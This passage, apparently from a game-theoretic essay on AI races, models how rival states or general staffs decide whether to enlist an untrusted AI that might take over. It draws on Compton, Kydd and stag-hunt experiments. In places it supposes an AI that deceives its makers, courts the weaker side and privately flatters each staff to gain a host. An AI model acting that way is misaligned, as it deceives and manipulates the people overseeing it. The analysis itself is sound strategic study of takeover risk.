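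If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. Suppose its lead is 0.3 and its safety level is s. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − 0.3, so it would get at most about s − 0.3, compared with s(1 − e) if it stays behind. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if s is greater than 0.3/e. If e is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e is 0.5, it chooses 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%.

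This frontrunner takes risks to stay in front, whereas the one in the Subversion world does not. Roussel and colleagues get a different result because they treat the choice as all or nothing, as they think governments would, and let catastrophe be far worse than defeat. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is no worse than defeat by a bitter enemy.

In the older model, openness can also raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with e at 1 and capabilities drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows either capability, and 67% if both teams know both. Inspectors who showed two staffs exactly how close the contest was might therefore make restraint harder, unless they could also show that both were holding back.

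An AI looking for a host would do well to approach the weaker side first, as Agent-4 does, and the stronger side can't protect itself from that by declining to enlist the AI.

### When defeat looks as bad as a takeover

Some states would regard conquest as the end of everything they care about. The American government in Katzke and Futerman's example is one of them, so it accepts a 10% risk of losing control of its own superintelligence to avoid a 20% chance that China builds one. If D is the loss in either case, the expected loss is 0.1D from building and 0.2D from waiting. The choice would be the same if D were a thousand times larger, because it depends only on which probability is lower.

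The conclusion is sensitive to how the two losses compare. Suppose the Chinese system would also have a 10% chance of escaping control, and defeat is only a fraction x as bad as a takeover. Waiting then costs

0.2(0.1 + 0.9x)D.

This is greater than 0.1D only if x is above 0.44. A government that thought life under Chinese dominance would be a third as bad as losing to the AI would wait. (As in the paper, the state cares about survival and gains nothing from victory as such.)

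If L equals D for the two general staffs, a staff that holds out after its enemy enlists the AI gets the worst outcome whether or not the AI is loyal. Enlisting the AI too gives it some chance of escaping that outcome, however small, so it will do so at any level of danger short of certainty. The game can therefore be neither harmony nor chicken. A staff may still leave the AI alone if it is sure its enemy will too.

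The situation is worse if one side is already losing. Suppose each army values victory at 1 and both defeat and an AI takeover at 0. Without the AI, the stronger army has an 80% chance of winning and the weaker has 20%. If only one army enlists the AI, that army wins unless the AI takes over. If both enlist it, they have equal chances of winning. Suppose also that the chance of a takeover is 50% whether one army enlists the AI or both do.

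| | Stronger army | Weaker army |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| It enlists alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both enlist | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 |

Each army's temptation threshold is its chance of losing the war without the AI, which is 20% for the stronger army and 80% for the weaker. The weaker army will enlist the AI, and the stronger will then have to do the same. The weaker army prefers this outcome, with a payoff of 0.25, to mutual restraint, with a payoff of 0.20. From its side the game is therefore deadlock, and it would gain nothing from an agreement merely to refuse the AI.

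The weaker army might accept an agreement that also ended the war, since a peace worth 0.6 to each side would be better for it than enlisting alone. The stronger army would be giving up a war it expected to win, but that war is no longer an option. Its choice is now between the peace and the 0.25, though generals who are winning might not see it that way.

The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly ranked the outcomes differently. In 1942 Edward Teller asked colleagues on the American atomic bomb project whether an explosion might set off a nuclear reaction in the air's nitrogen. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory. According to an interview that the writer Pearl Buck published in 1959, Compton thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

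Buck also reported the risk Compton would tolerate. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives it as three in a million, while Horgan (2015), in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as one in three million. The 10% risk that the government accepts in Katzke and Futerman's example is more than 30,000 times even the larger figure. If Compton had put the chance of a German bomb at 20%, a limit of three in a million would imply that he considered the end of humanity about 67,000 times as bad as Nazi rule.

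The story is weak evidence. Hans Bethe, a physicist who worked on the problem, later wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Bethe's objection that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but simply impossible. According to Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer felt that fear of a German bomb left them no option but to continue while they tried to work out the risk. The calculations came out well, so nobody had to choose between accepting a Nazi victory and risking igniting the atmosphere.

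The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expresses the opposite ranking. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that similar reasoning could lead officials in an AI race to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. If one side holds Compton's ranking and the other holds the slogan's, they are in the mixed game. The first would refuse an AI with a 1% chance of treachery, while the second would accept one with a 20% chance.

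To satisfy a rule like Compton's, someone must also be able to calculate the risk. Moral Weights' *The Selfish Moratorium*, which shares some authors with the 2026 model, points out that the bomb's designers understood its mechanism precisely, while the control of superintelligence is still an open scientific question. No general staff could show that an AI already caught deceiving its makers had less than a three-in-a-million chance of betraying them too, so under Compton's rule they would have to refuse to enlist it.

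### When each side trusts its own AI more

Bethe told Horgan that Compton kept worrying about atmospheric ignition because he had never seen the calculations. The two men worked on the same project against the same enemy, yet they held very different views of the danger. Rival factions have less chance to share what they know, and each may believe that the other's AI is the dangerous one.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* works out what this belief does to the race. Suppose a state thinks its own AI is safe with probability s and its rival's with probability t. As before, V is the prize, I the investment and D the loss in a catastrophe, and the loser gets no share. Going first is worth sV − (1 − s)D − I, and letting the rival go first is worth −(1 − t)D. The difference is

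sV − I + D(s − t).

If s and t are equal, D cancels, which is why Tan argues that a shared danger does not deter. If the state trusts its own AI more than its rival's, going first is worth an extra D(s − t), which Tan calls the saviour premium. The worse the catastrophe would be, the larger the premium. The table shows the advantage of going first over going second when V is 4, I is 1 and s is 0.8.

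| The state's belief about the rival's AI | D = 20 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Less safe than its own (t = 0.7) | 4.2 | 12.2 |
| Equally safe (t = 0.8) | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Safer than its own (t = 0.9) | 0.2 | −7.8 |

At D = 100, a difference of just over one percentage point in the state's favour is worth more than the whole investment, so the state would rather go first than second even if the prize were worthless. Tan concludes that those who worry most about catastrophe, and who distrust their rivals' precautions, have the strongest incentive to race. But the bottom row, which Tan doesn't discuss, shows that a state that thinks its rival more careful would rather let the rival go first, and that this preference grows stronger as the danger increases.

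The premium compares going first with going second, so it does not affect how going first compares with neither state going. With s at 0.8 and D at 20, going first against a rival that will hold back is worth −1.8, whatever the state thinks of the rival's AI. Two states that both see a premium on going first can therefore still be in an assurance game, and the one that fears catastrophe more also gains more from a truce. But the truce is more fragile, because each state now loses 6 instead of 4 if it goes second.

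Confidence in one's own AI does more harm. If s rises to 0.9, going first is worth 0.6 even against a rival that is certain to hold back, so restraint fails.

Two rivals can easily each believe that their own AI is the safer one. Tan cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has argued for being at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk, who presented xAI as a corrective to the misaligned systems of OpenAI and Google. Sam Altman of OpenAI has described an American-led, democratic AGI as the only hedge against authoritarian ones. Each developer knows its own precautions in detail but hears about its rivals' precautions mainly when something goes wrong. There is also a selection effect, since people who thought their own project was the most dangerous would be unlikely to stay in charge of it.

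Sometimes both are right, in a sense. To the American government, a safe AI is one that does what Americans want, so an AI that faithfully obeyed Beijing would not qualify. The Chinese government can say the same about an AI that obeyed Washington. Part of what each calls the danger of the other's AI is therefore the danger of losing to the other country. That part belongs in L, and evidence about the technology won't remove it.

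When rivals disagree about the technology, the most optimistic one tends to decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues make this point about AI developers, using the term "unilateralist's curse". Suppose the danger is above every faction's threshold, but each faction has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be below. The chance that at least one enlists the AI is then 19% with two factions and 41% with five.

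If the same AI makes an offer to both general staffs, a saviour premium is harder for either to justify, because copies of one AI are either all loyal or all treacherous. A staff could still believe that its own officers would watch the AI more closely than the enemy's would, and the AI could privately tell each staff that its officers were the more watchful.

Sharing safety methods with a rival might help, and neither side would have to trust the other's intentions. If sharing its methods raised one state's confidence in the rival's AI from 0.7 to 0.8, the advantage of going first over going second would fall from 4.2 to 2.2. But if the exchange raised confidence in both AIs to 0.9, each state would again gain by going first. The danger would fall from 20% to 10%, and the states would no longer fear it enough to hold back.

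## How much each side must trust the other

A staff that would never be the first to enlist the untrusted AI may still do so because it expects the enemy to. Its choice depends on how likely it thinks the enemy is to hold back. The required trust, q*, is the lowest probability of enemy restraint at which holding back is the staff's better choice.

Suppose one enlistment brings all the danger, so that p1 and p2 both equal p. A staff can then make two mistakes. If it enlists the AI while the enemy holds back, it does worse than it would have by restraining, and the difference is pD − (1 − p)W. If it holds back while the enemy enlists, it accepts defeat where it could have had an even contest, which costs it (1 − p)(W + L)/2. Restraint is the better choice when the first mistake, weighted by the chance that the enemy restrains, is worse than the second, weighted by the chance that it enlists.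 The two balance at

q* = [(1 − p)(W + L)/2] / [pD + (1 − p)(L − W)/2].

The top of the fraction is the loss from the second mistake, and the bottom is the sum of the losses from both. The table gives the fraction's value for a 20% danger, with W set to 1.

| Stakes | Cost of enlisting when the enemy restrains | Cost of restraining when the enemy enlists | Required trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1, D = 9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 44% |
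| L = 5, D = 9 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 71% |
| L = 9, D = 9 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| L = 1, D = 99 | 19.0 | 0.8 | 4% |

Fear of defeat doesn't tempt a staff to go first, so the second column is the same in the first three rows. But it does make misplaced trust more harmful. A staff that expects occupation if it loses must be 71% sure that its enemy will hold back before it does the same, while one that expects only a bad peace needs to be 44% sure.

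Required trust also falls as the danger grows. With L at 1 and D at 9, it is close to 100% when p is just above the temptation threshold of 10%, so a danger that only just removes the temptation to go first does very little to keep the peace. Required trust falls to 63% when p is 15%, 26% when p is 30% and 11% when p is 50%.

### Does imperfect verification suffice?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a treaty against building superintelligence could survive without reliable inspection. In a trust dilemma, a state has reason to break the treaty only if the probability that the other is keeping it drops below a critical level, q*. This level is always below certainty, and they add that it falls as the gap in payoffs between mutual restraint and a mutual race widens. They think the gap is enormous, so they conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work.

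The paper's payoff table doesn't match this argument. As printed, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it holds back while the other builds, 1 if both build and 0 if it builds alone. Holding back is then better whatever the other state does, so the game is harmony and requires no trust. The text clearly describes an assurance game, so the 2 and the 0 were probably swapped. If building alone is worth 2, as assumed earlier, and holding back alone is worth 0, a state loses 8 by building when the other holds back and 1 by holding back when the other builds. The required trust is then one ninth, or about 11%.

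The claim about the gap is only partly right, because a wider gap between the two equilibria can either lower or raise the required trust. The gap is the denominator of the fraction above. Raising D from 9 to 99 widens it from 1.8 to 19.8 and cuts required trust from 44% to 4%, as Katzke and Futerman would expect. Raising L from 1 to 5 also widens it, from 1.8 to 3.4, but increases required trust from 44% to 71%, because fear of defeat adds the same amount to the numerator and the denominator, which brings the fraction closer to 1.

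This is a difficulty for the paper's argument, which assumes that states fear defeat as much as a takeover and gain nothing from victory itself. W is then 0 and L equals D, so the formula reduces to (1 − p)/(1 + p) and no longer depends on the size of the catastrophe. At a 10% risk of losing control, required trust is 82%. It rises to 90% in the paper's own example, where the United States would be sure to build superintelligence first, because waiting is better only if the chance that China builds it is below 10%. The paper's other dangers, a great-power war and a concentration of power at home, make building less attractive and would lower these figures, but by an unknown amount.

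Inspections can create enough trust without being perfect, but they must catch more enlistments when there is less trust to begin with. Suppose the staff that needs 71% trust initially sees a 50% chance that the enemy is holding back. If inspectors who would catch 60% of enlistments and never raise a false alarm find nothing, the staff's trust rises to just over 71%, which is barely enough. If its trust had started at 20%, the inspectors would have to catch about 90% of enlistments.

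Inspection can also lower the trust required, if it gives warning early enough for the other side to respond. Suppose inspectors catch half of all enlistments in time for the other army to enlist the AI too and fight on even terms. On average, a betrayed staff then loses less and a cheating staff gains less, so the required trust falls from 71% to about 35%. Inspectors who report only after the radar has failed don't help in this way.

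Katzke and Futerman are optimistic partly because a superintelligence project has features that an enlisted AI lacks. They draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring good enough to show compliance often reveals enough to threaten a state's security. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the problem is worst when a technology's military uses look like its civilian ones and when it is integrated into the rest of the state. A giant data centre for superintelligence is separate from the rest of the state, so inspectors could check on it without learning much else. But to establish that no untrusted AI is helping an army, they would have to search its command network, and they would learn how its air defences work.

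### The safer choice when nothing is known

A staff may have no idea what the enemy will do. For such cases, the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a rule called risk dominance in 1988. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) explains the rule and compares it with alternatives. Suppose an outside observer thinks each staff's trust in the other is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If required trust is 44%, the observer expects each staff to restrain with a probability of 56%. Since 56% is more than 44%, restraint is the better choice. If required trust is 71%, the observer expects restraint only 29% of the time, so enlisting is better. Between two evenly placed rivals, restraint is therefore risk-dominant when required trust is below 50%.

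Van Damme and Carlsson ask whether the reader would accept a bet that pays $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar one, but costs $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both would be richer if both accepted, but accepting makes sense only for someone at least 90% sure that the stranger will accept too. They think many people would hesitate, even if the two could talk first.

When defeat is as bad as victory is good, restraint is the safer choice in this sense if

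p / (1 − p) > 2W / D.

The left side is the odds of a takeover. The temptation threshold is at odds of W/D, and a staff that knows nothing about its enemy should hold back only when the odds are at least twice that. If D is 9 times W, the temptation to go first ends when the chance of a takeover reaches 10%, but restraint becomes the safer choice only at 18%. If D is 99 times W, the two thresholds are 1% and 2%. A greater fear of defeat widens the gap between them. With L at 5 and D at 9, restraint isn't the safer choice until the danger reaches 31%. Between 10% and 31%, both staffs would prefer to leave the AI alone, and could safely do so if each were sure of the other, but without that assurance each has good reason to enlist it.

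When the two sides need different levels of trust, restraint is risk-dominant if those levels add up to less than 100%. If a staff that fears conquest needs 71% and its enemy dreads the AI and needs only 4%, restraint is still the safer choice (75% in total). It is not if the enemy needs 44% (115% in total). One side's dread of the AI can therefore offset the other's dread of defeat, provided the side that dreads defeat knows that its enemy dreads the AI.

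### Beliefs about beliefs

Holding back requires a lot of trust. A military staff must believe that the AI endangers its own side, or it would enlist the AI first. It must also believe that the enemy sees the AI as a danger to itself, not just as a danger in general. And it must believe that the enemy knows the staff shares this fear, because even a frightened enemy will enlist the AI if it expects the other side to do so.

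Doubts at each level compound. Suppose a staff will hold back only if it thinks the enemy is at least 44% likely to do the same. It sees a 70% chance that the enemy fears the AI enough not to go first, and a 60% chance that such an enemy would trust the staff enough to hold back. Together these give a 42% chance of restraint, which is below the threshold, so the staff enlists the AI. It does so even though it fears the AI, believes the enemy probably does too, and believes that an enemy with that fear would probably trust it.

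Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, distinguish three problems. Mistrust is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, misperception is a faulty view of its actions, and misunderstanding concerns beliefs about beliefs. Inspectors mainly correct misperception. They can report that the enemy's servers are empty today, but not what the enemy thinks the staff is about to do.

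Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to favour acceleration until countries can coordinate using common knowledge of the risks. Their model assumes that both countries see the same benefits and dangers, and they list private information and differing perceptions among its omissions. These omissions simplify the model but remove much of the difficulty, because countries can share a great deal of knowledge and still lack common knowledge.

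### A thousand confirmations

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows how much common knowledge can matter. Two players face one of two coordination games, and only one of them is told which. Even if a long chain of "I know that you know that I know" is true, they may be unable to act as they would if the game were common knowledge.

The example applies easily to the two staffs. Suppose the AI's danger is equally likely to be 5% or 20%, and staff A runs tests that show which it is. At 5%, A will enlist the AI whatever B does. At 20%, A's computer automatically sends B a message, B's computer automatically confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is. Both staffs fear occupation, with L at 5, so at a danger of 20% each needs 71% trust.

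If B hears nothing, it concludes that the danger is almost certainly 5% and that A is enlisting the AI, so B enlists it as well. Now suppose the danger is 20% and A has sent its message but received no reply. Either the message or the reply was lost. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost (50.3%), because a reply can be lost only if the message arrived. A's trust therefore cannot be higher than 49.7%, so A enlists the AI. If B received the message but got no answer to its reply, it has the same doubt about whether the reply arrived. B knows that A enlists the AI if the reply was lost, so B enlists it too. The same argument applies at every later step, so even after a thousand confirmations, when both staffs know that the AI is dangerous and that the other knows, they still enlist it.

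The result depends on how much each staff must trust the other. If L were 1 instead of 5, each would need only 44% trust, and A's 49.7% would be enough. Restraint could then hold as soon as the first message arrived. The paradox arises only when enlisting is the safer choice, so a shared danger great enough to make restraint risk-dominant also makes communication much easier.

*Faulty Communication* finds that the result still holds when messages are timed more realistically, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. But the reasoning requires each staff to be certain that the other will follow it through every step. A staff that thought its enemy would stop counting confirmations at the third and hold back would have reason to hold back too. The practical remedy is to avoid confirmations altogether by having both delegations read the test results in the same room.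 Each sees the other read them, so the results become common knowledge at once.

### Two slightly different estimates

Each staff will have only its own imprecise estimate of the danger, close to the other's but not identical. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) showed in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that such small errors can settle which equilibrium two players reach. As the errors shrink towards zero, reasoning alone forces both players to choose the risk-dominant option.

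To see why, suppose the staffs have offers from two separate AIs, each with the same independent danger p, and that L is 5. A staff that estimates the danger at below 10% enlists its AI whatever the enemy does. A staff whose estimate is just above 10% thinks the enemy's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower. It therefore sees a nearly 50% chance that the enemy will enlist regardless, but it would need almost 100% trust to hold back at that level of danger, so it enlists. The same reasoning then leads a staff with a slightly higher estimate to enlist, and so on, until the danger is high enough that 50% trust is sufficient for holding back.

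A similar process runs downwards from high estimates of the danger. Above 43%, a second AI is so dangerous that restraint is best whatever the enemy does. A staff with an estimate just below 43% needs hardly any trust that the enemy will restrain itself, and it puts the chance of that at about 50%. It therefore restrains, which reassures a staff with a slightly lower estimate. The two processes meet at 21.6%, so at a danger of 20% both staffs enlist. Mutual restraint would also have been an equilibrium at 20% if both had known the exact figure and known that the other knew it.

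| Case (W = 1, D = 9) | Going first stops paying | Restraint becomes the safer choice | Joining in stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate AIs, L = 1 | 10% | 10.5% | 11.1% |
| Two separate AIs, L = 5 | 10% | 21.6% | 43% |
| One enlistment brings all the danger, L = 1 | 10% | 18.2% | never |
| One enlistment brings all the danger, L = 5 | 10% | 30.8% | never |

The theory can guarantee restraint only if, at some level of danger, restraint is best whatever the other side does. The last two rows say "never" because no such level exists when the second enlistment adds no danger. Fear still spreads upwards from 10%, so both staffs enlist below 18.2% or 30.8%. Above those figures, no reassurance spreads downwards. Restraint is then possible and is the safer choice, but if each staff expects the other to enlist, both can still do so.

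Van Damme and Carlsson make the same argument about Rousseau's stag hunters, with the number of hares in the forest in place of the danger. If hares are abundant, no one hunts the stag. A hunter who sees somewhat fewer may still suspect that another hunter suspects that someone has seen enough hares to give up on the stag, so he leaves too. They concede that Rousseau assumed his hunters had far less foresight than this. General staffs probably fall somewhere between Rousseau's hunters and these, and two or three steps of such suspicion seem much more credible than thirty.

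### A small chance of a reckless rival

In that argument, the staffs disagree a little about one fact. Leaders also differ for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as how much they want victory or how they would feel about losing their country to a machine. Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) studies the two leaders from their model of the provocative extremist, but without the extremist. The hawkish act is now building new weapons, and each leader's private cost of doing so is independent of the other's. The gain from arming alone, μ, is small, and d is again the loss from being the only one unarmed. Nearly every leader would like both to stay unarmed, except the rare ones whose cost is below μ, who arm no matter what.

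Suppose d is 10, μ is 0.1, and costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. Only 1.25% of leaders are committed to arming. But the small chance of meeting one makes leaders with costs up to 0.22 arm too, which raises the share to 2.8%. At that share, leaders with costs up to 0.38 also arm, which raises it to 4.7%. Within fourteen such rounds every leader arms, even though both leaders almost surely wanted to avoid that outcome.

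The unravelling is complete when F(c)d ≥ c for every cost c, where F(c) is the share of leaders whose cost is c or less. The threat from less reluctant leaders is then enough to make any leader arm, however reluctant. If leaders with low costs are rare enough, the condition fails at some cost, and leaders with higher costs can refrain from arming.

With an untrusted AI, a staff's private attitude might be how bad it thinks a takeover would be (D). Let the danger be 20% and W and L be 1, so that a staff with D below 4 enlists the AI whatever its rival does. If D is equally likely to be anything from 3.9 to 9, about 2% of staffs do this. Fear of them leads others to enlist, so the share climbs to 3.5%, 4.8% and 5.9%, and keeps rising until even a staff with D at 9 enlists, although it needed only 44% trust to hold back. But if D ranges from 3.9 to 20, the share starts at 0.6% and stops at 0.8%,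 because so many staffs dread a takeover that the few reckless ones frighten hardly anyone. A shared danger can therefore stop the contagion if rivals generally believe that almost everyone is well above the threshold, not just slightly above it.

Jervis blamed such spirals largely on leaders who don't understand them. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, leaders understand the spiral perfectly and still arm, which counts against Katzke and Futerman's suggestion that two states could sustain an agreement just by showing each other that they are reliably rational. Making one side's attitude public would help more, because Baliga and Sjöström point out that no contagion can occur if everyone knows one player's preferences. Everyone might know the preferences of a country whose own AI had publicly betrayed it. Its enemy would have no reason to suspect it of recklessness, and the country would only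 have to worry about the small chance that its enemy was reckless.

### Is a promise worth anything?

A promise by each staff to leave the AI alone may not build trust. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that in games of this kind such a promise conveys no information. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) gives Aumann's example. Two players get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. A player who has decided not to cooperate still wants the other to cooperate, because 8 is better than 7, and so will make the same promise as an honest player.

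The two staffs have the same incentive. With a danger of 20%, L at 1 and D at 9, a staff that plans to enlist the AI gets −1 if its enemy holds back and −1.8 if its enemy enlists too, so it loses nothing by promising restraint and may gain 0.8. Harsanyi changed his own theory because of Aumann's argument. He and Selten had ranked the equilibrium that is better for both players above the risk-dominant one, but by 1995 he was relying on risk dominance alone.

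Other economists doubted that talk is so useless. Joseph Farrell observed that its value depends largely on when the speaker decides what to do. A speaker who has already chosen to defect will lie, but one who has yet to choose may reason that keeping the promise is best if the other side believes it. Charness's laboratory test supports this distinction, which suggests that promises between the staffs would help most before either had replied to the AI, and would help little once either might already have replied.

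Baliga and Sjöström offer a stranger solution, in which the unfriendly message is the informative one. Before choosing whether to arm, each leader says either "dove" or "hawk". Ordinary leaders, who strongly dislike arming, say "dove". So do the few who are bent on arming, since they want the other side unarmed. Leaders in between, who mostly want to do whatever the other does, say "hawk". If both say "hawk", each knows that the other is not bent on arming, and neither arms. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", the ordinary leaders stay unarmed and accept a small risk that the other leader is bent on arming.

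The in-between leaders accept a higher chance of an arms race in return for knowing what to expect. Identifying themselves also interrupts the spread of fear, because ordinary leaders no longer have to worry about facing someone slightly more nervous than themselves. If fanatics are rare enough, talk can reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero. Talk works only because most leaders are in an assurance game, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma every leader would arm regardless of what anyone had said.

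It is hard to imagine two general staffs settling on this code in the middle of a war, particularly the rule that two hostile statements lead to peace. There is also always an equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages. But Baliga and Sjöström find historical parallels for all three kinds of speaker. Churchill proposed a naval holiday to Germany, hoping to stop the battleship race, and would have kept to it. Hitler signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to keep. Ronald Reagan denounced the Soviet Union in 1983 and later concluded successful arms talks with it. Churchill and Hitler sent much the same message, so a staff that receives a warm assurance from its enemy cannot tell from that alone whether the enemy means it. A staff that had already decided to cheat would at least not say bluntly, "We will use it if you do."

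### Reassurance that costs something

A signal is more convincing if a dishonest side would lose too much by sending it. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy players can reassure each other with such signals if they will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy players will. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe Kydd's model as two rounds of the same game, with smaller stakes in the first. Each state is either benign, preferring mutual cooperation to exploiting the other, or hostile, preferring the reverse. Trust is the probability that the other state is benign.

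In Yoder and Haynes's version, a benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other, and these payoffs are reversed for a hostile state. Either gets −1 if the other exploits it and 0 if neither cooperates. If there were only the second round, a benign state would need at least 50% trust to cooperate. If it has only 20%, the first round can still reveal which states are benign, provided the stakes are between 40% and 67% of those in the second. Below 40%, a hostile state gains by cooperating at first in order to cheat later, so early cooperation doesn't show that a state is benign. Above 67%, the risk of being exploited deters a benign state from cooperating in the first round. Between those limits, only benign states cooperate in the first round, so two that have done so can trust each other completely in the second.

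Offensive realists, who hold that states must always assume the worst about each other, object that a signal will almost always be either too safe to be informative or too risky to send. Kydd answers that suitable stakes exist at any level of trust above zero. He is right, but the range of suitable stakes narrows as trust falls. At 20% trust, the highest suitable stake is about 1.7 times the lowest. At 5%, the stakes have to lie between 10% and about 11.1% of those in the second round, and no diplomat could measure a concession that precisely. In their own laboratory test, Yoder and Haynes found that the signals worked in the predicted direction but more weakly than the theory implies.

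Cutting the line to the AI would do little to reassure the other staff, because the AI can get in touch again within minutes, so a staff that meant to cheat would gladly do it. A local ceasefire is a bigger sacrifice and shows that a staff is not desperate for victory, but it doesn't show how the staff regards the AI. A better signal might be for each staff to publish everything it knows about the AI's deceptions, to its own soldiers and allies as well as to the enemy. A staff that truly intends to refuse the AI would lose little by this, while one that plans to put the AI in charge of its air defences next month would have to justify that plan to the people who operate them.

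## What experiments show about restraint under a shared danger

The payoffs can be used to calculate how much trust a player needs to hold back, but only observation can show whether people hold back when they need that much trust. Economists have paid people to play stag hunts since about 1990. Later experiments added a disaster that strikes every player, and two studies from 2026 had people and language models act out a race between AI companies.

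### Stag hunts played for money

*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) was the first laboratory study of the stag hunt. With the payoffs scaled down here for simplicity, the safe choice paid 8 whatever the other player did, while cooperating paid 10 if the other player also cooperated and nothing otherwise. Cooperating was therefore the better choice only for a player at least 80% sure that the other would cooperate. Thirty people played without communication, changing partners between rounds, and overwhelmingly made the safe choice. Players always both cooperated when each could first send a non-binding message, but not always when only one could.

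Players in that game had unusually good reason to believe each other. Someone who intended to make the safe choice got 8 whatever the other player did, and so gained nothing by lying about it. A general staff that plans to enlist the AI gains if its enemy holds back, so promises of restraint between the two staffs would be less credible than the players' promises were.

Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled data from eight stag-hunt experiments without communication, including this one. The 970 players were split across 90 sessions and changed partners within their session. The table shows six of the games.

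| Required trust | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in round 8 | Lowest and highest session in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 91% | 96% | 92% and 100% |
| 50% | 69% | 90% | 70% and 100% |
| 69% | 73% | 53% | 36% and 69% |
| 75% | 60% | 56% | 0% and 100% |
| 80% | 41% | 13% | 0% and 50% |
| 88% | 52% | 0% | 0% and 0% |

People cooperated less when cooperation required more trust, and this pattern grew stronger with experience. When the required trust was below 50%, which makes cooperation risk-dominant, nearly everyone ended up cooperating. Above 50%, risk dominance predicts that everyone will play safe, but people often did not. In the 75% game, some groups settled on full cooperation and others on none. These groups came from three experiments with somewhat different designs, which may explain part of the difference.

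One of the pooled experiments, published by Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck in 2001, includes the exact game that the two staffs face when the danger is 20% and each fears defeat as much as a takeover (W = 1, L = 9 and D = 9). Required trust is 80%. In the first round 70% of the 64 players cooperated, and in the eighth 55% did, with sessions ranging from 13% to 88%. That is much higher than the 13% in the table for Cooper's game and its copies, which also require 80% trust.

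The games differ in how much players lose by a mistake compared with what they gain by reaching the better equilibrium. In the staffs' game, the loss from enlisting against a restrained enemy and the loss from restraining against one that enlists together equal that gain, as they always do when one enlistment brings all the danger. In Cooper's game, the two losses add up to five times the gain. Battalio and colleagues also ran a version of their game with both losses ten times as large. Required trust stayed at 80%, but cooperation in the eighth round fell to 31%. In most of the table's games, players lose a lot by a mistake relative to the gain, so the table probably makes the staffs' prospects look worse than they are.

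However, two staffs at war may choose only once, without seven rounds of practice. If 70% of players cooperate and partners meet at random, both cooperate in 49% of pairs, one cooperates while the other plays safe in 42%, and both play safe in 9%. Two staffs that behaved like those students would both leave the AI alone only about half the time, although both would prefer that outcome.

In a new experiment, Dal Bó and colleagues had people play sixteen stag hunts at once. Cooperation was lower than in the earlier studies when the required trust was in the middle of the range, so the setting matters as well as the payoffs. Paying some players in lottery tickets, a method meant to make people indifferent to risk, made no difference. The players seem to have worried more about what the others would do than about risk in general.

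Another experiment bears on Conitzer's suggestion that rivals might use a very dangerous AI out of habit, having used weaker ones for years. Duffy and Fehr (2014), in *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games*, had anonymous players with changing partners play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a repeated stag hunt. Bad outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma did not carry over to the stag hunt, nor did good outcomes in the stag hunt carry over to the prisoner's dilemma. This is mildly encouraging for rivals whose race becomes more dangerous, since they may still cooperate after a past of mutual distrust. But the players were shown the new payoffs, while two armies would have to notice for themselves that theirs had changed.

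### A disaster that strikes everyone

In a stag hunt, the disaster falls only on the player who trusted the wrong person. In 2008 Milinski and colleagues published an experiment in which the whole group faced a disaster, meant to represent dangerous climate change. Barrett (2013) describes the rules in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. Six players started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, without speaking to the others. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept whatever money they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90% chance that everyone would lose it all.

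If all six players give €2 a round, each ends with €20 for certain. If nobody gives anything, each can expect €4. When the other five give their full share, a player who gives nothing keeps €40 if the disaster doesn't happen, which is €20 more than by cooperating, but ends up €20 worse off if it does. Since W and D are both 20, the temptation threshold is 50%, far below the 90% danger. This is therefore a six-player assurance game in which one defection brings the full danger.

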